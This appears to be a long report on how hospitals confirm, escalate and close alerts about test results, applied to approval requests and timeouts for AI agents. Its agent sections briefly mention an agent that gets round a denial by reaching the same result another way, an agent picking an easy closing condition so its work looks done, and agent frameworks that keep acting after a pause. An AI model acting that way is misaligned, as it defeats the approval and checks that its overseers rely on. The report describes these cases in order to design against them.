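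A reviewer could defeat the check by copying the text of the request. A short form makes this harder. It could ask which server the action affects and whether anyone can undo it, and offer several plausible answers with none selected in advance. The form takes longer than clicking "approve", and people who fill it in fifty times a day will soon do so without thinking, so a team should use it only for actions that are hard to reverse.

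The number of mistaken approvals this would prevent is unknown, but a team can estimate it by occasionally sending reviewers test requests whose description doesn't match the command, for instance because it names the wrong server. The software would block the command whatever the reviewer answered. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 such requests with a simple button and 10 of 100 with the form, the form prevents two-thirds of the mistaken approvals.

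## Acknowledgement and whether action follows

Read-back shows that somebody heard a result correctly, but the patient is no safer until somebody acts on it. For an alert to help, it must reach the recipient's phone or inbox, the recipient must open and understand it, and someone must do what it calls for. The recipient needs to understand both what the result means and whose job it is to respond. Software can log delivery and opening automatically, so hospitals often count an alert as dealt with once someone has opened it.

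These events don't always happen in order. Clinicians in the US veterans' health system can deal with a result in the patient's record without opening the alert, according to VA OIG (2021), the system's inspector general. If two clinicians receive the same alert and one opens it, the other's copy stays in the inbox. An unopened alert may therefore concern a patient who has already been treated.

*Clinical audit* compared 100 abnormal blood results with the charts of patients on hospital wards. In 32 cases, staff had written the result down, told the medical team and acted. In another 27, someone had acted, but the chart didn't include the result or show that anyone had told the team. The chart showed none of these steps in 39 cases, and staff had told the team without any action following in only two. On those wards, most failures therefore occurred before the result reached the team. Malpractice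 claims show more failures after a clinician has acknowledged the information. In Physicians Insurance's *Safe Practices for Diagnostic Results*, the most common reason for a claim was that a clinician had acknowledged information but not followed it up (39%), compared with 30% for failing to report it at all. Claims may exaggerate this difference because a recorded acknowledgement is useful evidence for a patient's lawyer.

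### Opened and unopened alerts

The most detailed evidence comes from a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked every alert that radiologists there sent about outpatients between November 2007 and June 2008. The radiologists marked 1,196 of 123,638 X-rays and scans as abnormal enough to need action. The study calls these alerts critical, but many concerned a possible new cancer, which needs a response within weeks, not minutes.

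The researchers counted an alert as opened if any recipient clicked on it within two weeks. A reviewer who didn't know which alerts had been opened then searched the charts for a response, such as a call to the patient or an order for another test. If the chart showed no response, the researchers phoned the clinician to ask whether they had done anything that wasn't recorded. If nobody had acted within four weeks, they counted the alert as lacking timely follow-up.

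*Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) used much the same method for 1,163 alerts about four laboratory tests, including one each for hepatitis C and prostate cancer. The table combines the two studies.

| Alerts | Number | No timely follow-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, opened | 979 | 71 | 7.3% |
| Imaging, unopened | 217 | 21 | 9.7% |
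| Laboratory, opened | 1,044 | 67 | 6.4% |
| Laboratory, unopened | 119 | 12 | 10.1% |
| Both studies, opened | 2,023 | 138 | 6.8% |
| Both studies, unopened | 336 | 33 | 9.8% |

In the imaging study, nobody opened 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% of all alerts had no timely follow-up. Follow-up failed for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five (p = 0.2). Opening an alert probably helps a little, because opened alerts failed less often in both studies and chance would produce the combined gap only about one time in 20. Still, somebody had opened 138 of the 171 alerts that failed across the two studies.

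Clinicians acted on most results whose alerts went unopened, often because they had learned of the result another way. Trainee doctors, who worked in the clinics at most one day every two weeks, had ordered 192 of the scans, and the alerts for 94 of these scans went unopened. The charts showed a response to 74 of the 94 results. The trainee responded without opening the alert in 34 cases, and another clinician responded in the other 40.

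In the imaging study, checking charts for action would have found more failures with fewer enquiries than checking whether alerts had been opened. If a manager had chased every alert still unopened after two weeks, 217 enquiries would have found 21 real failures and missed 71. Chasing every alert with no action in the chart after four weeks would have found all 92 with 131 enquiries. The share of enquiries that found a real failure would have risen from about 10% to 70%. The second method takes more work, because somebody has to read the charts, and it starts two weeks later. It would also miss patients whose chart records an action that nobody completed.

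In the laboratory study, the odds of no follow-up were about seven times higher when the result pointed to a new diagnosis than when the disease was already known. A patient with a known disease usually has a doctor treating it and may get the right care even if the alert fails, while a patient with a new disease depends much more on the alert. The overall failure rate of 6.8% therefore makes the alerts look more reliable than they were for patients with a new disease.

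A hospital can also raise its acknowledgement rate without knowing whether care has improved. In *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020) studied an Australian emergency department that began requiring a click on every radiology report for patients who had gone home. Acknowledgement rose from 70.6% to 100%, but the two figures measure different things. Before the change, a report usually counted as acknowledged because a doctor had mentioned the result in the discharge summary. Afterwards, it counted because a senior doctor, working through a list once a day, had clicked a button.

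The daily session probably helped, since somebody now looked at every report. Before it began, one unacknowledged report described a lung nodule about 2 cm across that might have been cancer. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether patients' care improved, and they suggest that doctors choose a specific action from a menu, such as contacting the patient. That would record only what the doctor intended to do, but someone could later check whether it was done.

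### Alerting two clinicians

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a scan at a Houston hospital, the software alerted both that person and the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard. Yet nobody opened 24% of the alerts sent to two people, compared with 12% of those sent to one. If two recipients each independently left 12% of alerts unopened, only about 1.4% would go unopened by both. In the study's statistical model, sending an alert to two people was also associated with about twice the odds of no follow-up (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48).

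Singh and colleagues suggest that each recipient may have assumed the other would respond. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that the follow-up was somebody else's job, which gives this explanation some direct support.

The evidence that the second alert caused the failures is weaker than the odds ratio implies. Follow-up failed for 8.7% of alerts with two recipients and 6.6% of those with one, an odds ratio of about 1.35, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.17). The odds double only after adjustment for the type of scan, the clinician's role and specialty, and whether the radiologist also telephoned. The adjustment is meant to compare similar orders with one and two alerts, but often this was impossible because every trainee's order produced a second alert under the hospital's rule.

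The study therefore can't separate the effect of a second recipient from the effect of having someone other than the regular doctor order the test. The latter alone could cause failures. The patient-safety site PSNet summarises interviews across the veterans' system in which staff described frequent problems with tests ordered by trainees, who often rotate to other sites. They also described unclear responsibilities when a stand-in covered for an absent clinician.

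Adding a second recipient can even reduce missed follow-up. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, investigated why so many positive stool tests for bowel cancer at the Houston hospital were not followed up. Patients posted their samples to the laboratory, where staff often couldn't tell which doctor had ordered the test. Staff entered a laboratory employee as the ordering clinician, expecting the software to alert the patient's regular doctor as well. Because of a wrong setting, it alerted only the employee. Of 117 such results, 29.9% had no follow-up within 30 days. After engineers corrected the setting, the share fell to 5.4% of 55 results. The numbers are small, but the drop was immediate, and follow-up did not improve similarly for results that had been reaching the right doctor all along.

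It seems to matter that at least one recipient can act and knows that the task is theirs. Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System*, built this into emails about test results that arrived after patients had left a Boston hospital. Each email went to the senior doctor in charge of the patient at discharge, who was responsible under hospital policy, with a copy to the patient's regular doctor. In a randomised trial, 76% of the responsible doctors who got the email knew about the results, compared with 38% of those who didn't get one. Among the regular doctors, the figures were 57% and 33%. The trial didn't compare this arrangement with one in which two doctors shared responsibility, so it can't show how much naming one responsible doctor helped.

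### Adding a conversation

For some of the Houston alerts, the radiologist also spoke to a clinician, usually by telephone. Excluding patients admitted to hospital soon afterwards, follow-up failed for three of these 206 alerts (1.5%), compared with 84 of the 745 sent electronically without a conversation (11.3%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.12, a much stronger association than the one for two recipients. The conversation made almost no difference to whether anyone opened the alert, perhaps because a clinician who had just heard the result had no need to read it.

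But the hospital required a conversation only for findings that threatened life or needed emergency treatment. Clinicians would probably have acted on many of those anyway. Some of the difference must come from the findings themselves, and the study can't show how much.

A later trial in Texas avoided this problem because the researchers didn't reserve calls for the most serious cases. In *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016), researchers identified 369 patients with an overdue follow-up for a possible cancer and emailed each patient's clinician. If the chart showed no response after a week, they telephoned the clinician or a nurse up to three times, and then told the clinic's director. The emails led to follow-up for 41 patients (11.1%). Of the 328 patients who went on to the telephone stage, 225 (68.6%) received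 follow-up.

This comparison favors the phone calls, because the emails had a week to work, whereas follow-up after a call seems to have counted until the final chart review, seven months after the original finding. By then, 73.4% of patients whose clinicians got emails and calls had had their tests, compared with 52.2% in a control group whose clinicians heard nothing from the researchers. The emails and calls together therefore added about 21 percentage points, but the trial can't separate their effects. More than a quarter of the patients in the email and call group still had no follow-up after all the attempts to reach someone. Calls to nurses worked about as well as calls to doctors, which bears on the question Valenstein left open.

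### What clinicians do after a critical call

Most of the Houston alerts were messages about dangers that develop slowly. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* looked instead at what happened after 1,870 telephone calls about critical results at Siriraj Hospital in January 2018.

For 1,406 of the calls (75%), the medical record showed only monitoring in the first 30 minutes. Clinicians treated the patient, ordered further tests or did both after 29.8% of potassium calls but only three of 193 glucose calls. On these figures alone, most of the calls look useless.

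Most of the patients did get treatment, though. Of the 182 glucose cases in the monitoring group, 78 were treated more than half an hour after the call. In another 68, clinicians treated the patient based on a bedside meter reading, so they may have known about the problem before the laboratory called. About 79% of the potassium cases in the monitoring group were treated after the first half-hour. Some of the untreated patients had chronic kidney disease, and their doctors may have decided not to treat a moderately high potassium level.

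Doing nothing about a high magnesium result was sometimes correct. Doctors give magnesium to women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, to prevent seizures. The treatment aims for a level of 5 to 9 mg per 100 mL, but the laboratory calls about anything above 4.7, so a call about one of these women may mean only that the treatment is working. Pre-eclampsia accounted for about four in ten of the high-magnesium cases that clinicians monitored.

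Some of the delays may still have been dangerous. Siriraj's critical list covers glucose below 40 and above 400. Half an hour matters much more when glucose is low than when it is high, but the study doesn't give separate treatment times for low and high results. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show which treatments happened because of the call.

### Effects on patients

There is good evidence that missed results harm some patients, but very little that better alerts prevent the harm. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child who went home before a urine test showed a bacterial infection. The team that discharged the child didn't know about the test, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with a severe infection and needed intensive care, but recovered. Staff at that hospital took 8.4 days on average to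 mark a result as "done", with department averages ranging from less than half a day to 44 days.

Nine months after the 92 neglected scans in Houston, 26 of the patients had a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers, and two had died of the disease that the scan had pointed to. These figures don't show how many would have done better with a prompt response. Clinicians acted on half of the 92 cases within a week of the researchers telephoning to ask about them, and without the study some of those patients might have waited much longer.

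Missed results are also fairly common. For *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* (2007), Wahls and Cram surveyed clinicians at veterans' clinics in the American Midwest. The 106 who replied recalled, from two weeks and about 9,100 patient visits, 52 patients for whom a missed result may have delayed diagnosis or treatment. Only about half of those invited replied, and their memories may be unreliable, but they couldn't report delays that nobody had discovered.

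Trials of better notification have mostly measured awareness or follow-up. The Boston emails doubled awareness among the responsible doctors, but in a later trial of the same system, doctors who were sent the emails recorded an action for 60.7% of the results that needed one, compared with 56.3% without the emails. The emails also cut the median time to action from 14 days to nine. Fewer patients returned to hospital within 30 days (22.8% compared with 31.1%), although chance could explain that difference. In another trial, emails about untreated infections had a larger effect, but they raised follow-up within three days only from 13% to 28%.

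The emails and calls in the Texas trial roughly halved the median time to a colon examination for patients with signs of bowel cancer, from 200 days to 104. But none of the studies discussed here shows that an alert system saved lives. Doctors found 13 cancers in the Texas trial's intervention group and 10 in the control group, too few to show an effect on health. Whitehead (2018), a systematic review of ways to follow up tests that are pending when a patient leaves hospital, called the evidence only "suggestive" and asked for research on health outcomes.

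### When an agent's alert should close

It is easier to check whether someone has acted on an AI agent's alert than on a hospital's. A laboratory can't tell whether a nurse has given glucose until another blood sample arrives, but a program can often check the state of a computer system within seconds. So an alert about a computer system should have a closing condition, a test that software can run and that passes only once somebody has dealt with the danger. For a server that is running out of space, the condition might be that at least 50 GB is free and customers can still pay.

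An approval request should stay open until a check shows that the action had the effect the user approved. Neither opening the notification nor clicking "approve" should close it. Approval gives the agent permission to act, but the command may still fail, stop halfway or do less than the user expected.

Once the condition is true, the alert should close for everyone, including people who never opened it. Otherwise the software will keep sending people reminders about problems a colleague has already fixed, just as a manager in Houston could have made 196 unnecessary enquiries about unopened alerts. If the condition is still false at the deadline, the alert should go to the next person on the fallback ladder, even if the first person has opened it.

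Sometimes the right response is to take no action, as with the magnesium results. The named owner should then be able to close the alert by recording a reason. A box marked "no action needed" would soon become another automatic click, so the reason should be something others can check, such as "this server holds only test data". If the owner wants to wait, the alert can stay open with a new date.

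A program separate from the agent should check the condition. The team should write the conditions for common problems in advance, because an agent that chose its own might pick one that is easy to meet, such as "the command finished without an error". If the checking program can't reach the system, the alert has to stay open because the condition hasn't been confirmed.

Some actions leave no state for a program to read. If an agent asks a salesperson to phone a customer with a warning, the call log can show that they spoke but not what the salesperson said. The team can close such an alert as "reported" instead of "verified", and ask a sample of customers what they heard. A flag about an agent's conduct needs both a software check and a person's report. Software can verify that the agent has lost its network access, but a reviewer has to judge what the agent did and record the finding.

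A team that follows these rules should judge its alerts by the share that met their closing condition in time. The share that people opened helps find delivery faults, but people could open every alert without solving any of the problems.

### An exposed password

Suppose an agent that reviews a company's code finds at 9:12 a.m. that a developer accidentally published a database password in a public file at 8:40. Anyone who has seen the file can read customers' orders.

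Somebody may already have copied the password, so the company has to replace it, not just delete the file. The agent alerts the database engineer on duty, giving the file's location but leaving out the password to avoid spreading it further. The developer gets a copy of the alert marked "for information".

The team has already written a closing condition for exposed passwords, with four parts:

- The live database rejects the old password.
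- It accepts the new one. Without this test, a database that was simply offline would seem to have rejected the old password.
- Every program that used the old password can connect with the new one.
- Nobody who logged in with the old password is still connected.

A separate program, with permission to make test logins, checks all four. The morning might then go as follows.

| Time | Event | What it establishes | Alert |
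|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | The alert reaches the engineer's phone | Delivery | Open |
| 9:20 | The engineer opens it during a meeting | Someone has seen it | Open |
| 9:25 | The engineer identifies the database and the effect of the change on a short form, then approves the replacement | The engineer understands the request | Open |
| 9:27 | The agent reports that it has replaced the password | A command has run | Open |
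| 9:28 | The checking program logs in with the old password | The danger remains | Open |
| 9:45 | The engineer gives the billing program the new password | All the company's programs can connect | Open |
| 9:50 | The agent cancels the old password, and a test login with it fails | Nobody new can use it | Open |
| 9:53 | The engineer ends a connection from an unknown address that began at 9:05 | All four parts are true | Closed |

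The agent's report at 9:27 was honest but wrong. Some databases can accept two passwords for a while so that programs can switch without interruption. The agent had added the new password but had not yet cancelled the old one. If it had cancelled the old one straight away, the billing program would have stopped working, because it had that password written into its settings.

If the engineer's approval had closed the alert at 9:25, the old password would have kept working and the stranger would have stayed connected. Even cancelling the password didn't disconnect the stranger, because the database checked passwords only at login.

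The connection at 9:05 also means someone outside the company may have read customers' orders, and changing the password doesn't undo that. This needs a separate alert to the security team, with its own owner and closing condition. The checking program should try the old password again the next day and after any repair to the database, because restoring an earlier backup could make that password valid again. If a test login succeeds, the original alert reopens.

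## When nobody answers

An alert that is still open at its deadline has to go to someone else. Most hospitals that have a set order of fallback contacts reach them by telephone. The most important details are how long each step lasts and who the last contact is.

### Fallback ladders in hospitals

Technologists in Emory's two core laboratories used to keep calling until they reached someone. Lusky describes the escalation procedure that replaced this in 2007. If the first call fails, the technologist records whom they tried and when, which adds the result to a list of incomplete calls that prints every seven minutes. Customer service staff work through the list, and the job never goes back to the technologist. If they can't reach anyone either, they call the resident on duty, a doctor in specialist training, who tries to reach the patient's doctor or nurse. As a last step, the resident tells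 the attending physician, a senior doctor, or phones an outpatient directly and sends them to the emergency department.

A result appears on the list only after a technologist has recorded a failed attempt, so it seems that a call nobody tried to make could go unnoticed. Comparing every critical result with the completed calls would reveal the missing calls.

At Stanford Health Care, if laboratory staff haven't reached a responsible person within 30 minutes, their supervisor contacts the pathology resident on call or the laboratory director. Under the policy, the time of that contact counts as the notification time. This puts a doctor in charge of the problem, but a report on notification times would show the case as a success even if the people treating the patient still didn't know the result.

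Other escalation procedures go up by rank. Bassett's *Critical Value Communication BMC* (2023) tells staff to message the intern, then the next doctor up if there is no response after 10 minutes.

A hospital in Palma, Spain, began having staff call 061, the emergency medical service, when they couldn't reach the doctor who ordered an outpatient's test. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues, 2019) reports that this considerably reduced failed notifications, but gives no figures from before the change. In 2017, staff failed to notify anyone of 14 out of 5,601 critical results. Thirteen came from the emergency room, where the 061 step doesn't apply, and one concerned an outpatient.

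That failure rate is very low, but it excludes another 26% of critical results that staff decided not to report. Many of these were probably repeat results, since the laboratory reported only a patient's first abnormal troponin from the emergency room. Even so, the true number of missed notifications could be higher. The protocol also set no time limit. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues cite American figures showing that laboratories gave up after an average of 20 minutes for hospital patients and 46 minutes for outpatients, and they recommend setting both the number of attempts and the time allowed.

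In the Nigerian survey, *Critical values notification*, 51 of the 69 laboratories that notified clinicians of critical results (73.9%) had no procedure for when they couldn't reach a caregiver. Another 65 laboratories didn't notify clinicians at all, so only 18 of the 134 surveyed (13%) had such a procedure. Forty of the 69 had no time limit for notification, so their staff had no set point at which to stop trying the first person and contact the next.

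### Northwell's rapid response calls

In late 2010, a patient died of a low haemoglobin level in an emergency department run by Northwell Health, a group of 23 hospitals in New York State. The laboratory called the department, but with many staff looking after many patients, the message never reached the right person (Newitt, 2019, *CAP Today*). Northwell reviewed other cases and found a few in which the laboratory had told the right staff promptly but treatment still came too late.

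Division chiefs met for six months to decide what to do. Dwayne Breining, who directed the laboratories, estimated that the existing system got results to the right place in time 99.9% of the time. The chiefs thought a redesign was more likely to damage that system than improve it, so they left it alone and added a second layer for four extreme results:

- glucose of 30 mg per 100 mL or less
- potassium of 2.0 mmol/L or less
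- potassium of 7.0 mmol/L or more
- haemoglobin of 5.0 g per 100 mL or less

A technologist who finds a hypercritical value calls the patient's unit and reads from a script that begins, "Do not hang up the phone. I'm calling with a hypercritical lab value." The technologist and the person who answers confirm the result by read-back and establish where the patient is. The technologist then asks whether the patient is already with a doctor or a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. If not, the technologist says that the laboratory will send the team and asks the hospital operator to send it.

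This call ends when somebody is examining the patient or on the way, whereas an ordinary critical call ends when a nurse has repeated the number correctly. It therefore also covers cases where staff hear about a result but don't act on it. The technologist can decide what to do next without medical judgement, because the script contains only one question that matters and either answer leads to a fixed step.

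Nobody wanted to lead the project at first. Some staff thought it was an overreaction to an event that might never happen again, and laboratory workers found it unnerving to be that close to patient care. The script reassured them, partly because it protected them from blame for a mistake. The rapid response teams worried about false alarms, so the laboratory went through its stored results and counted how often the four limits would have triggered a call, including the most in any day or week. The counts were small enough to satisfy the teams, and the real number of calls would be lower because many of those patients already had a doctor at the bedside. Hospitals also left out units where somebody is always at the bedside, such as intensive care wards.

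The replay showed how much work the calls would create, but it couldn't show how many of them would have helped a patient. A team planning to let a monitor wake engineers or cut off an agent's access could run the same test on its old logs. The team would also need people to review a sample of the cases and judge how many justified the interruption.

One Northwell hospital started the policy in 2012, and the others followed between 2016 and 2018. Clinical leaders reviewed every case in which the laboratory sent a team. They agreed that in about half, sending the team was reasonably likely to have prevented a very bad outcome. Breining points out that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The reviewers also belonged to the organisation that set up the policy, and Newitt doesn't report how many cases there were or how many similar patients died before and after the change. The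 estimate is too weak to show that the policy saved lives. The stronger reason to copy it is its low cost, since Northwell needed no extra staff or computers.

### When one cause silences everyone

A ladder with several people on it looks safer than it often is. Suppose three engineers fail to respond to 15%, 20% and 25% of night-time alerts. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

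0.15 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0075

or 0.75%, about one alert in 133.

Now suppose that 5% of the time something makes all three unreachable at once, such as a network outage or a company meeting with phones switched off. Each person's overall failure rate stays the same, so the other causes must account for less. In the remaining 95% of cases, the three fail about 10.5%, 15.8% and 21.1% of the time. The chance that nobody responds becomes

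0.05 + 0.95 × 0.105 × 0.158 × 0.211 ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, seven times the earlier figure. In the worst case, the others are always unavailable when the most reliable engineer is, and the whole ladder fails 15% of the time.

Adding a fourth engineer from the same office, who also fails 20% of the time, reduces the 5.3% only to about 5.1%, because the shared outage makes that person unreachable too. A fourth engineer with the same failure rate, but in another city, on another phone network and with no meetings in common, reduces it to about 1.1%. When choosing the next person for a ladder, it therefore helps more to ask what could make everyone unreachable at once than to look for the most reliable colleague. Palma's call to 061 is such a step because it doesn't depend on anyone at the doctor's practice.

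A team can count in its records how often nobody answered an alert. If real alerts are rare, it can send test alerts at random hours that only ask people to press a button. If people missed alerts independently at the rates above, three or more of 100 tests would go unanswered only about 4% of the time, so that result would suggest a shared cause.

Each step also takes time. The agent on the billing server had an hour to get an answer, so three people contacted in turn would get 20 minutes each. If the agent had only ten minutes, the software would have to contact all three at once, but it should still name one of them as the owner.

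### What an agent can do while it waits

A patient with a glucose of 31 gets worse while the telephone rings, but an agent can often pause, and many agents do work that isn't urgent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents in practical use, found that 66% were allowed minutes or longer to respond and that 17% had no set limit. Those figures describe how long users will wait for an agent, so they support short pauses but don't show that a company can leave a question unanswered all weekend.

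Pausing has a downside too. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that Claude Code asks for approval so often by default that a user can't start a large task and walk away. A user who comes back after lunch may find that the agent stopped at its first question.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares three ways the software running an agent can handle an unanswered approval request. It can refuse the request after a time limit, which keeps the work moving but answers on the user's behalf. It can wait forever, which leaves the decision to the user but may stall the work. Or it can wait and send one reminder. Of the five products besides his own whose handling Joshi could see, four waited without a limit. This evidence comes from one developer's notes, which don't record the versions tested, but it suggests that many products have no fallback ladder for approvals.

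Joshi has a different rule for tasks that nobody is watching. If a schedule starts an agent at 2 a.m., any action that needs approval should fail at once, with a message that nobody was there to ask. An agent told only that it was "denied" may try to get the same result another way. Joshi also thinks software should use the message that started the current piece of work to decide whether someone is watching. Otherwise a single message at 5 p.m. could make the user seem present all night. Failing at once suits a company with nobody on call. If an engineer is on duty, the request should go up the escalation ladder before the agent gives up.

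Several recent designs do more than wait or refuse. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, an expired question can go to the superior of the agent that asked it, along with the evidence and the name of whoever should have replied. The superior can clarify the question, give the work to another agent or drop a requirement that no longer applies. A missing answer never counts as an acceptance. The system also checks beforehand that the recipient isn't waiting for the asking agent, since the two would then wait for each other forever. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each approval a deadline, after which the agent follows a safe default the organisation has set in advance. These rules are sensible, but they leave the organisation to work out which default is safe.

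A team also has to test that the pause works. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used agent frameworks held back every action after a pause, cancellation or timeout, and an email sent despite the pause can't be recalled.

### Choosing a default after a timeout

An agent that gets no answer can stop, continue, undo what it has done, or move to a safe state, where it can wait without doing much harm. The choice depends on how much harm waiting would cause and how much the agent might cause by acting without an answer.

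| Default | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Waiting costs little and the action is hard to undo, such as deleting payment logs | The agent stops halfway and leaves customers' records split between two databases |
| Continue | Waiting does serious harm and someone has approved the action in advance, such as renewing a website's security certificate before it expires | The situation is not the one that person had in mind |
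| Reverse | The agent's last change is doing harm and the old version still exists, such as a faulty payment setting | Restoring yesterday's database erases today's orders |
| Move to a safe state | Stopping on the spot and carrying on are both dangerous | The agent can no longer reach the safe state when it needs to |

An agent that renews the certificate after a timeout is relying on earlier approval rather than treating silence as a "yes". Somebody with the authority to approve the renewal has already done so, for that one action and under stated conditions. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, is stricter about risky actions. The user can authorise whole classes of risk in advance, but the agent must always wait for an answer to a permission request or a high-risk confirmation.

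The best default can also depend on the time of day. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database when it finds two conflicting versions of some records, and nobody answers its question about which to keep. Waiting causes a loss of 1 unit an hour, because support staff have to search both databases for every customer. Guessing which records are right has an expected loss of 50 units. Moving everything back to the old database causes a loss of 20 units in wasted work and then 0.1 units an hour in delay.

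| Wait until someone answers | Stop | Continue | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (overnight) | 9 | 50 | 20.9 |
| 81 hours (a holiday weekend) | 81 | 50 | 28.1 |

Stopping costs less than moving the records back if someone will be available within about 22 hours. The agent should therefore stop and wait for the morning at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, but move the records back at 11 p.m. on the Friday before a holiday Monday, when stopping would cost nearly three times as much. The software must account for when the next person will be available as well as how risky the action is. A team that tests its default only on ordinary weekdays would miss its failure over a long weekend.

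*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Oversight should also depend on the harm a delay could do, since a risky, irreversible action may still be better than a long wait.

### When stopping is dangerous

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the answers came late.

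More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) of a public hearing the following March. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

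A self-driving car that stops when it is unsure usually avoids a crash, and traffic can go around one stopped car, but hundreds of them block the road. According to Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered the requests may have mattered as well as the speed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

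Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute and normally receive 30. If an outage raises this to 80, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 12 minutes to reach the front. A company that planned for the average number of requests would have had no warning, because its staff could easily handle the usual 30 a minute.

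The outage may also have cut off some of the people and machines that needed to communicate. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out mobile phone networks along with the traffic lights. The outage led the cars to request help and also slowed the response, but it is unclear how much lost connections contributed to the delay, because Waymo attributes it to the backlog and doesn't mention them.

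The city's route to Waymo was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor then tried his contacts among Waymo's executives and got through almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Someone with authority was available all along, but the dispatchers had no such contact.

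Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars now continue by default instead of asking, which should reduce requests but also means that people check the cars' judgement less often. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must answer first responders' hotline calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

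Neither change settles what a car should do while its request goes unanswered. Smith distinguishes between a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, and one that keeps moving safely or reaches what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the side of the road. During the outage, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, but by then some cars were probably boxed in. A car that heads for the kerb as soon as it sends its request is more likely to get there than one that first waits for the request to time out.

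The same order works for software. In *Research-Native by Construction*, agents save the conversation and a copy of their files before any wait without a time limit, then announce that they have paused. An agent moving customer records could finish the current batch and check that the two databases agree before it sends its question. If nobody answers for days, each customer's record will still be complete and in one place.

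## Alert volume and revising the list

Someone who doesn't answer an alert may be asleep, be offline, or have 80 other alerts to read. Adding more fallback contacts doesn't reduce overload and can worsen it, because each unanswered alert then goes to several people. Sending fewer alerts helps, but somebody has to decide which ones to drop, and hospitals have rarely checked what happened to the patients they stopped calling about.

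### How volume affects clinicians

In 2009, researchers held focus groups at two American veterans' hospitals and asked 44 staff, most of them primary care clinicians, what made it hard to follow up abnormal test results. The most common complaint was the number of alerts (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011, *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*). One clinician reported 60 to 70 alerts a day at two to three minutes each, or two to three and a half hours a day. Another counted 150 on a fairly ordinary day.

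The time estimate may be high. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* cites a 2012 study of computer logs in which primary care doctors received an average of 56.4 alerts a day and spent about 49 minutes on them, less than a minute each. A later study counted 77 inbox notifications a day. But even 49 minutes is hard to find when none is set aside for alerts. Clinicians in the focus groups dealt with them after their last patient, and some came in at weekends.

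Many alerts needed no response. One clinician received copies of surgeons' alerts as a backup, and thought the workload would halve if every department looked after its own. Another got half a dozen messages about one referral, but only wanted to know the appointment date or whether someone had cancelled it. When several blood results for one patient arrived together, each produced its own alert. Some features clinicians asked for already existed. One had learned only the day before, after eight years in the job, that the software could sort alerts by patient.

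*The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction* describes a 2013 survey of nearly 2,600 primary care clinicians, in which 70% said they received more alerts than they could manage and 30% had missed results, delaying care. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, examined 88 investigations of delayed diagnoses in the veterans' health system and found that too many notifications contributed to the delay in 20 of them. In one case, a clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Because all 88 cases involved delays, they can't show how much more often overloaded clinicians miss results.

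In another of the 88 cases, a clinician had set the software to send notifications only for abnormal results. One test had no cut-off in the system, so the software never marked its results as abnormal, and the clinician missed an abnormal one. Nobody would notice such a fault from the inbox, which looks the same when every result is normal.

In 2017, the veterans' health system set out to remove low-value notifications, but the average for a primary care doctor fell only from 128 a day to 116. The trade news site TechTarget reports that neither increases nor decreases in volume had a measurable effect on burnout among 6,459 clinicians. The 9% cut may have been too small for doctors to notice.

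Complaints aren't a reliable measure of the problem either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

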